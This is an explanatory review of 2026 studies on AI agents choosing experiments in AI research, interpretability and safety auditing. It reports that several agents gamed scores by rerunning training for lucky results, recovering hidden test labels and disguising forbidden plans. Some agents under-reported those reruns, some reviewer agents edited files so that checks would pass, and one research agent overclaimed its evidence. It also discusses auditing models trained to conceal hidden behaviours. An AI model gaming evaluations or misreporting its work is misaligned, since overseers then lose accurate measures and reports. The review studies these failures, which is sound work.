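Some agents deliberately exploited this. Wen's agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. They found ways to avoid relying on the weak teacher. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and one agent told the strong model to choose it. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also recovered some hidden test labels by watching how the score responded to changes in their predictions. The researchers had not foreseen any of this. They disqualified the entries they caught, and found that limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict.

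Chen and colleagues hid their test examples better and had a model inspect the agents' code. A later review of all 1,601 methods found cheating in 39. In 26 of those cases, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that was already good. The review relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it could miss an agent that didn't write down its intentions.

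In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the current leading models, which they attribute partly to their careful prompts and task design. Other tests have found much more cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested before. The model's apparent capability depended heavily on how the evaluators treated those cases.

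### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI set agents a harder problem in the same style. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the group's test of whether an agent can match a recent human invention it has never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to devise a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Each agent was given a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of processor time, but had no internet access.

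The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, a model gets one score for each attempt, so it gets little information about which part went wrong. The new method also uses written feedback, such as error messages, and turns it into a much more detailed training signal without needing a stronger model as a teacher.

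Neither agent found a method comparable to the human one. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, apparently by reusing earlier methods. Its version also trained more slowly, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows that they did this knowingly. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol did not report its own reruns at all.

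The human method is a demanding standard because Epoch AI picked a published success, and nobody counted the ideas that other researchers tried without success in the same period. Two agents working on one problem are also a small sample. Still, 3,000 hours is 75 times the TasteVal budget, and the agents had a score to guide them throughout.

Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. It may have misread the evidence, since a bug can make a good method fail.

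Suppose Fable 5.1 had started out 95% sure that the published method worked. If a first implementation of a working method fails half the time, and a useless method fails 95% of the time, three independent failures would lower its confidence only to 73%. Three failures caused by the same bug would lower it even less. Looking for the bug would then be a better next experiment than trying another method.

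The results of these studies are consistent with each other if agents are good at searching among known ideas when feedback is quick, but much weaker at finding new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect this, and warn that progress on TasteVal may slow once it requires original ideas.

### What the score leaves unexplained

A score lets the agent compare very different methods and drop a bad idea without understanding why it failed. It also means people don't have to judge every proposal. But the agent can raise the score without identifying the underlying problem. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both relied on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. In the press-statement example, this could reduce false answers whether the model had been confused or deceptive, so the company would have a better score and still not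 know which problem it had.

Finding out why a method works takes a different kind of experiment. To learn what made the sycophancy methods succeed, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with some of the options removed.

| What the agents could use | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on example answers, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Ordinary training on example answers, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
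| The same, plus a penalty for straying from a teacher version of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Changing what the training rewarded made a large difference, but more freedom over the data had no clear effect. Much of the remaining improvement seems to have come from a better teacher, which the agents made by shifting the model's internal activity away from sycophancy. Each condition was a single run on one small model. The comparison still identified a cause that the agents had exploited in the unrestricted search without isolating it, although three of the four runs would look like poor choices to anyone who wanted only the highest score.

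Agents do investigate causes when this helps them raise the score. Wen and colleagues found that their agents often removed parts of a method to see which ones mattered. Wen and colleagues also argue that an agent can read the training logs, find out why a run collapsed and rescue an idea that a search based only on the final score would discard. But an agent has no such incentive to learn where its method will stop working. Before anyone tried the second weak-teacher method on code, an agent could have checked how much the method relied on the strong model's initial guesses. That experiment would not have raised the score on chatbot replies, but it could have given the researchers early evidence that the method would fail on code.

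## Choosing experiments to explain a model's internals

An agent that only has to raise a score can ignore why a method works, but interpretability researchers want to know why. Many of their experiments take seconds, so interpretability looks like a good field for letting an agent choose experiments. However, it is harder to tell when the agent has found the right explanation than when it has raised a score.

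### Circuits, features and interventions

Most language models process text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information already at each position. Activations are the numbers these components produce. A circuit is a set of heads and MLPs that together carry out a task, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

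Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations at one position, h, as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ z_f d_f

Here b is a constant, d_f is the direction of feature f, and z_f is how strongly the feature is active. At any one time, z_f is zero for most features. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as text in Portuguese.

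Researchers can see which texts activate a feature or which words a head attends to, but this only reveals correlations. To test causes, they intervene. In activation patching, they copy a component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measure how the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations and let the model continue generating text.

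Experiments on a model's internals suit automated selection because a researcher can change one component and leave the rest of the network alone, and repeating the run gives practically the same result. The yeast robot's growth test, by comparison, had 25% noise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that patching every component takes one run of the model per component, and that a faster approximation can first pick out the promising ones. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system of agents that can choose from a library of 32 methods.

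### Two accounts of one attention head

Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and one attention head attends to "Mary" just before the answer. The head may copy the recipient's name, or it may copy whichever name came first. If the recipient's name has come first in every prompt so far, both explanations fit all the results, and a hundred more such prompts would provide no information about which is correct.

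Changing the giver to Mary distinguishes the two accounts. A head that copies the recipient should now attend to "John", while a head that copies the first name should still attend to "Mary". If the two accounts are equally probable and each prediction is 90% reliable, this prompt should provide on average 0.531 bits of information about which account is correct.

The result still wouldn't show that the head affects the answer. To test that, the investigator can run the model on the original sentence, replace the head's output with its output from another sentence, and measure how much the model still prefers "Mary" to "John".

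| Sentence that supplies the patch | Head copies the recipient | Head copies the first name | Head has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same, but Mary gives the drink | Preference falls | No change | No change |
| The same, but about Anna and Peter, with Peter giving | Preference falls | Preference falls | No change |

If the three explanations are equally likely and their predictions are certain, each patch provides 0.918 bits of information, and the two together provide the full 1.585 bits needed to identify the correct one. An investigator who used only the sentence in which Mary gives the drink could not tell a head that copies the first name from a head that does nothing.

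*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises using pairs of inputs that differ in a controlled way, as these do. It also warns that a patch can carry several correlated pieces of information, or put the model into a state that ordinary text would not produce. Several circuits may also implement the same behaviour. If another head takes over when the investigator patches this one, the preference won't change even though the patched head normally affects it. The table omits this explanation, so its list is misspecified.

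An agent may miss the useful prompt even when it asks the right question. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes its own prompts to investigate heads like this one. To test whether position or identity mattered more, it proposed "David and Lisa met David's friend. Lisa gave". But David is both the first name and the person who isn't giving, so the two accounts above make the same prediction. Another of its prompts, "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", would have separated them, but the agent had written it to test whether the head responds to verbs other than giving.

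### Comparing an agent with fixed results

To use Bayes' rule, an investigator needs explanations that exclude one another. The explanations "copies the recipient's name" and "helps to complete sentences about giving" can both be true of the same head, because they describe it at different levels. An investigator who listed them as rivals would have to divide the probability between two true statements. Haklay and colleagues point out that equally valid explanations may differ in abstraction or framing, which makes an agent's answer hard to grade.

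They graded their agent against six published analyses in which human researchers had identified a circuit and explained its parts. Two analyses covered the sentence about Mary and John, in different models. The other four covered comparing numbers, completing acronyms, recalling the colours of objects and tracking which object is in which box. Each circuit had between 8 and 64 components, which the researchers had sorted by function into two to seven groups.

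The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, received the circuit and investigated one component at a time. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It could patch activations, see where a head attended, and use the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they would predict. It made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component analysis.

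For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation straight away. The results came from applying the tools to ten prompts, with the prompts for patching chosen at random. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions. The agent that chose its own experiments did about as well as the model given fixed results. Both came fairly close to the human analyses but did not consistently match them.

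The grading could hide a benefit of choosing experiments, so this result doesn't show that choosing them is useless. GPT-5 only had to pick among a few descriptions, so a precise explanation could earn the same mark as a vague one. Haklay and colleagues also note that the grading gave no credit for testing whether hypotheses held for new kinds of prompts, which their agent did and the model with fixed results couldn't do.

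Some of the published descriptions are also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (a word or word fragment) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this behaviour. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published description.

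Claude had also memorised some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John sentence, it listed the individual heads and their functions without running any experiments. It had never mentioned that it recognised the task while analysing it. For the task about objects in boxes, it could guess a mechanism close to the published one.

To see how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Both systems got much worse once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so they must have been using the evidence. Below that level their accuracy barely changed, perhaps because they relied on memory or because the remaining real results still showed the pattern.

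Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. One set of weights determines where a head attends (KQ) and another determines what it writes (OV), so they swap each set separately and average the effects:

distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. Groupings are scored from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, and those of the model with fixed results from −0.09 to 0.02.

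The measure could help researchers choose the most coherent of several runs. But it depends only on the grouping, so an agent could group the heads correctly, describe their function wrongly and still score well.

### Writing down what would refute a hypothesis

Memorisation is less of a problem if the circuits are new. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. The programs show what each of the 163 components does.

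The HYVE system observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and then writes a validation plan. The plan includes a prediction, the intervention that will test it, and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis. HYVE then writes and runs the code. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HYVE proposes another, up to three per component.

One component detected whether a token was the letter x. HYVE planned an experiment that would test its whole hypothesis about this component. It would swap the component's activations between x and other tokens, in both directions, and check whether the output changed as if the tokens themselves had been swapped. HYVE also proposed that a component in a spam detector combined information from earlier words, but it planned only to disturb the component at the spam words and check whether performance dropped. Performance would probably drop whether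 or not the component used earlier words, so the result couldn't support that part of the hypothesis.

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four models. Two people gave the plans for 17 components scores from 0 to 2, based on whether the plans really tested the hypothesis.

| Model | Component roles correct | Overall tasks correct | Plan rating | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
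| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

The component scores are less impressive than they look, because there were only five possible roles and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. GPT-5.4 wrote the best tests but often failed to run them, while Claude ran its code reliably but tested less of what it had claimed. The three stronger models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, so their difficulties were in testing those hypotheses.

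Testing improved the answers. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation step, the share of tasks that HYVE identified correctly fell by 10 percentage points with Claude and 14 with Gemini, but only 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen.

Claude Code, a general programming agent, also analyzed 31 of the circuits, using the same Claude model without HYVE's fixed steps. It identified the overall task just as often (76.7%), but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the model, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. An evaluation that checked only whether the agent identified the task would miss this difference.

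The ranking changed when Khan and colleagues tested the agents on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers. Some of the circuit's components seem to contain the answer but have little effect on the output. Claude explained eight of the ten correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks in the small transformers, explained only one. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because the logit lens could read the answer from it. Interventions are meant to prevent this mistake, though one circuit is too little evidence to rank the agents.

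### Searching a dictionary of features

HYVE gives its agents a component to explain. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an agent a concept and has it search a dictionary of 131,072 features for the one that best represents it. The 20 concepts include Portuguese, tax filing and descriptions of clinical symptoms. The agent writes its own texts, then checks which features they activate most or how strongly they activate particular candidates.

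Tan and colleagues tested ten agents and compared the features they chose with features chosen by experts. A feature's selectivity score is 100 if it always responds more strongly to texts that express the concept than to similar texts that don't, and 0 if it does no better than chance. To score steering, a language model rates from 0 to 4 how much of the concept appears in the steered output. The steering score is the improvement in this rating over both unsteered output and output steered in a random direction, as a percentage of 4.

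| | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Best agent on each measure | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |

On the four-point scale, the expert features increased the presence of the concept by about 2.3 points, and Grok's by 1.3. The gap is partly because the agents could measure activations during the search but could not test steering. Some of the expert features also came from a public collection of features already used for steering.

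Some of the agents' experiments were well chosen. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which activated the candidate at 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which activated it at 24.5. The candidate was responding to the letters c-a-t, which more sentences about cats would not have revealed. Opus rejected it and found the experts' feature.

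Other agents ran an informative test but, as in Battleship, gained little from it because they misread the result. Opus 5 compared a Portuguese sentence with its English translation, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English one (4.5 against 3.8). Steering with this feature produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2 tested its symptom feature on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and dismissed the resulting activation of 70.3 as negligible.

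Running more experiments didn't guarantee a better result. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score after writing an average of 39 texts and testing 32 features per search. Opus 5 came a close second with 78 texts and 80 features, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 texts and came seventh.

A concept may also have more than one good feature. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice (88.8 against 85.0). Sol's feature still got a much lower overall score because the benchmark also rewards features that are among the most active in the dictionary, and Sol's activated fairly weakly. The better choice depends on whether a researcher wants to detect Portuguese, produce it or find the model's main representation of it.

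The reverse task is to start from a feature and explain it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, which tests competing explanations of a feature. For each explanation, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't, then revises the explanation based on the failures. InterpAgent found that one feature responded to informal French, whereas a standard method had described it as responding to knowledge about technology and troubleshooting.

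Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence that revision helps, because InterpAgent could produce up to four revised explanations for each original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A fairer test would compare the original with a single revised explanation on new texts.

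InterpAgent can also report that a feature has no single explanation. For one feature, the explanations "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" did about equally well, so the agent reported both. This is more useful than picking one, since the feature may respond to both.

### Checking the agents' conclusions

If agents misread their own results, someone else has to check those results. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had agents review 30 pieces of interpretability research by reading each report, running its code and testing whether the findings held elsewhere. Research agents had produced 20 of the pieces, and people had produced the other 10.

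In one case, a research agent proposed a circuit for the Mary and John task and concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" it. The circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the correct name, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong one. In another case, disabling the proposed circuit had 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. The research agent ran the right control but still claimed that the circuit was important.

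The reviewing agents agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. They caught 67 of the 87 problems that people found, plus 51 that people had missed. When Bai and colleagues didn't let the agents run the code, agreement fell to about 45%. The agents usually finished in under an hour, compared with 2.2 hours for a person. But only one expert, an author of the paper, reviewed each piece, so the study can't show how often two experts would have agreed.

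In early trials, the reviewers sometimes edited the files they were reviewing so that a check would pass. They also missed 20 problems that people found, including a result that a research agent had presented as an average over several tasks when it came from only one.

### Whether internal tools help an auditing agent

A safety auditor usually cares about a model's behaviour and will use internal tools only if they reveal more than asking the model questions does. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

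With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best addition was a tool in which another model writes many openings for the target to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Tools for examining the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse.

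Part of the problem was how the agent chose its experiments. When it could write the start of the target model's reply, it often picked words that the target would probably have used anyway, so the result revealed little. Steering a model towards honesty made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent time investigating them. Features from a sparse autoencoder helped with a model that opposed AI regulation, raising the success rate from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. But having another model write varied openings for the target's replies led to 15 successes out of 16.

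The benefit also depends on what is hidden in the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes tests on models with planted clinical biases, in which using an internal tool took up two of the auditing agent's turns. All three tools helped the agent find biases about race, but steering made it worse at finding biases about age.

An internal tool can only help if it reveals something that the conversation hasn't. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, give a formula for the limit. If I is the extra information that the tool's output provides about a model's next decision, the gain in accuracy is at most

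√(½ I)

with I measured in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models to make decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only if logging is off. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining it. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

Asking the models to explain themselves worked at least as well as any internal tool when their explanations were truthful. When the explanations weren't truthful, tools that use gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these three tools mostly show what the input contains, while gradients show which parts the model uses. An automated search of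 78 experiments over about 25 hours found only modest further gains.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because the training that plants them leaves unusual traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted in *Would this change your answer?* In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. An agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" were misleading the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies. Each investigation used 5 to 15 such edits and cost one or two dollars, not counting the computing to run Gemma.

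Karvonen and colleagues then asked other agents to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the predictions, even after an overnight search for better ways to use them. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never how the two were connected. One of the tools describes activations in words, and its descriptions explicitly included the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

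Defenders argue that these tools are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the models named the cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that generating the right hypothesis was the hard part. Their agent didn't know which behaviour to look for, whereas Karvonen's cases started from a known one. Internal tools may therefore be more useful for finding a problem than for explaining it.

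In most of Karvonen's cases, an auditor can edit the prompt and see how the model's behaviour changes. That is harder when the auditor wants to know whether a model underperformed because it recognised a test, since the model may still recognise the test however the prompt is edited. An auditor might instead steer the model away from a feature for "this is a test" and see whether its answers change. Karvonen's results don't rule out this approach, because they excluded steering and patching. But an agent would need to find a feature that controls the behaviour as well as detecting it, and the agents that Tan and colleagues tested were much further behind experts at finding such features than at finding ones that detect a behaviour.

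## Choosing which safety studies to run

An agent that searches for a feature or audits a model is working on a question that someone else has judged worth answering. Choosing the question is a bigger commitment. A safety team might have to decide whether two people should spend four months studying the false answers that models give under pressure or ways to fool a monitoring system. No score compares the two studies, and the team will probably never learn what the rejected study would have found. Researchers therefore mostly test whether AI models can make such choices by comparing the models with human experts.

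### Predicting which proposals researchers prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The team started with 93 proposals people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some of its own. For each of 45 questions, Claude wrote 80 new proposals and, with some human guidance, narrowed them to three. One question was how to anticipate attacks on a monitoring system when nobody has designed tests for those attacks. One proposal for answering it was to measure whether a model attacks such a system more successfully after reading records of its own earlier interactions with the system.

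Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the 135 proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them read each proposal, scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The whole process took about ten minutes per proposal.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Before the discussions, the preferences agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion. Confidence alone raised agreement only to 59%, and discussion alone didn't raise it at all. Averaging the two partners' original scores didn't raise it either, so the discussions probably did more than cancel out random errors. But the 68% comes from only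 about 60 comparisons and is the highest of six figures for different levels of confidence before and after discussion, so luck may have contributed.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

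The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time.

| Pairs | Other researchers | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 | 77% | 60% |
| 74 pairs written for different questions | 76% | 69% (61% with the questions hidden) |
| 18 pairs written for the same question | 82% | 31% (47% with the question hidden) |
| 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals | 70% | 62% |

The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so most models are indistinguishable from chance and from one another. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers in the last row could also be due to chance. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so a model's score partly depends on how well it predicts that person's taste.

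The models had particular trouble choosing between proposals written for the same question. They tended to prefer whichever one answered the question more directly, although they were instructed to ignore this. An agent with this tendency would favour studies that closely follow the wording of a request over better ones that reinterpret it. The models also made little use of their own judgments of novelty. When Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal was more novel, the answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences.

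One reader objected that the researchers had agreed clearly only after talking to each other, while the models had no chance to discuss anything. One of the benchmark's creators accepted this and offered a narrower conclusion, that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. The creator still preferred giving models more time to reason over staging a debate between them, because a capable model should use that time more efficiently. With more reasoning, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60%, but most of the other models didn't clearly benefit. The researchers' existing scores from before their discussions could answer part of the objection by showing how often someone working alone matches the final labels, which might be no more often than Fable 5 does.

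In an informal trial in December 2025, the team entered two AI-written proposals, from a set of 40, in the first selection round for the fellowship without revealing who had written them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. The trial suggests that models can write some competitive proposals, but people chose which two to enter.

### Predicting what researchers did next

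Another approach is to compare a model's ideas with research that people later published. In August 2026, one group tested whether models could work out the follow-up experiments in four recent safety papers, given only each paper's main finding. Seven models proposed up to 64 experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether any proposal varied the same thing as a hidden experiment. A proposal counted as a match even if it predicted the wrong result. The figures for single models are averages over four runs.

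| Subject of the paper | Hidden experiments | Found by GPT-5.5 | Found by Fable 5 | Found by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model values partway through training | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Whether models notice words that someone else put in their replies | 12 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 10 |
| How early training data affect alignment | 9 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Misbehaviour that appears only with certain cues | 7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |

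The results varied more from paper to paper than from model to model. The models in the last paper had been trained on a mixture of poisonous fish recipes and harmless recipes for other dishes, and they misbehaved only when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the paper's seven hidden experiments were about inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad behaviour together with an instruction that asks for it, so that the model behaves better without the instruction. None of the models being tested connected the fish result to inoculation prompting.

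The models did suggest other sensible experiments. GPT-5.5 proposed making the fish recipes harmless and the others poisonous, to test whether fish were special or any cue would work. The experiment could be very informative, but it earned no credit because the authors hadn't run it.

The models also had no reason to choose carefully in this test. Fable 5 found 2.8 of the second paper's 12 hidden experiments when it made four proposals and 6.0 when it made 64. A team that can run only four experiments would still have to choose them from the 64 proposals.

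A researcher building a similar benchmark pointed out a mistake in the group's check for memorisation. The check had flagged Claude Haiku 4.5 as remembering the third paper, which came out after Haiku did. The group admitted that it had used the wrong training dates and that its check was poor. It then asked the models to name each paper's authors, and no model could name any for the third paper. Three models named four of the fish paper's five authors, most of whom had worked together on a well-known earlier paper. Those models still found very few of the fish paper's experiments, so memory probably didn't help much.

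The critic was more worried about the small number of papers and runs, and about whether the group had got the models to perform at their best. The critic also doubted that a main finding determines which experiments should follow, because in some papers many directions would have been justified. One remedy is to count only the experiments needed to test the main claim. The group partly agreed, but said there is no standard way to decide which experiments to hide. The turn to inoculation prompting, for example, was one good direction among several, and a model that chose another would look as if it had failed.

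Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, made the same kind of comparison for whole fields of research, which spreads the risk that a single paper took an unusual direction. They gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI, none of them safety. They then compared the models' proposals with papers that people published between January and August 2026. A language model summarised each document under five headings, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. A match under one heading has the weight

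w = −log₂ p

where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. In the area of automated research, 19% of human papers share a problem with another and 4.5% share an approach. A matching problem therefore has a weight of 2.4 and a matching approach 4.5.

Human papers covered only 11–14% of one another's ideas, and the models' proposals covered, on average, 18% as much as that. The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations much more often than their approaches and plans. Giving the models more information about the field or having them write up to 17 times as many proposals did little to close the gap.

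Matching is a doubtful measure of taste, though. Llama 4 Scout, an old model, matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers score 192 documents, half of them proposals by models and half papers from 2026, without telling them which were which. On a 100-point scale, the models' proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation and 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals that no human paper matched scored 26 points lower for expected success, and the rest scored 15 points lower. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked.

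The comparison favours people in two ways. Reviewers identified 86% of the models' proposals as AI-written, which may have affected the scores they gave. The researchers had also seen their own results before publishing their papers, and ideas that fail are seldom published. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so stronger models might do better.

### Decisions made during a study

Choosing a proposal is only the first decision in a study, and researchers often have to change direction when early results disappoint. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on all of these decisions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas, or characters, that language models adopt are structured and how far people can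 control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for calls to the model and further credit for processors. It then wrote a paper, which one or two of the original paper's authors graded.

They rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and started with hypotheses much like the original authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up too early. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tables agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then spent its remaining 100-plus hours arguing that no method of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the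 original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

A negative result from a weak test is a poor reason to abandon an idea. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 50%, and the test it runs would detect a real effect only 30% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. A negative result lowers the probability to 42%. If the test could detect a real effect 90% of the time, the same result would lower it to 10%. So a larger test would have been a better next experiment than another quick one on a less promising idea. Both agents tested their most ambitious hypothesis first and gave up on ideas quickly, so they ended up with their least interesting one.

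The agents could have learned this from the other AI systems that reviewed their drafts, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. In fifteen rounds of self-review, the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. When one lenient outside reviewing tool recommended acceptance, the agents gave that verdict too much weight. They also left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

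The personas agent did make one finding that interested Kirgis and colleagues. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect. The authors found no sign that either agent had misrepresented its results to make them look better.

Two studies are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. A software fault made the agents lose some of their working context, 14 times in one run and five in the other. A repeat of the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same problems, although this agent used up its money in just over two days. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than Claude Opus 5.5 on TasteVal, so newer models might do better in open-ended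 studies too. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team calls the findings tentative and plans to test more papers and newer models.

Anthropic has compared models with its own researchers on individual decisions from real work. According to Gaugr, a company blog, researchers found 129 moments in coding sessions from early 2026 when a person's decision had sent the work off course. They showed a model only what had happened up to that point and asked it for the next step. A judge then compared the model's choice with the person's. Claude Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51% of the time and the later Claude Mythos Preview 64%, according to jc-aiwiki, which summarises the study.

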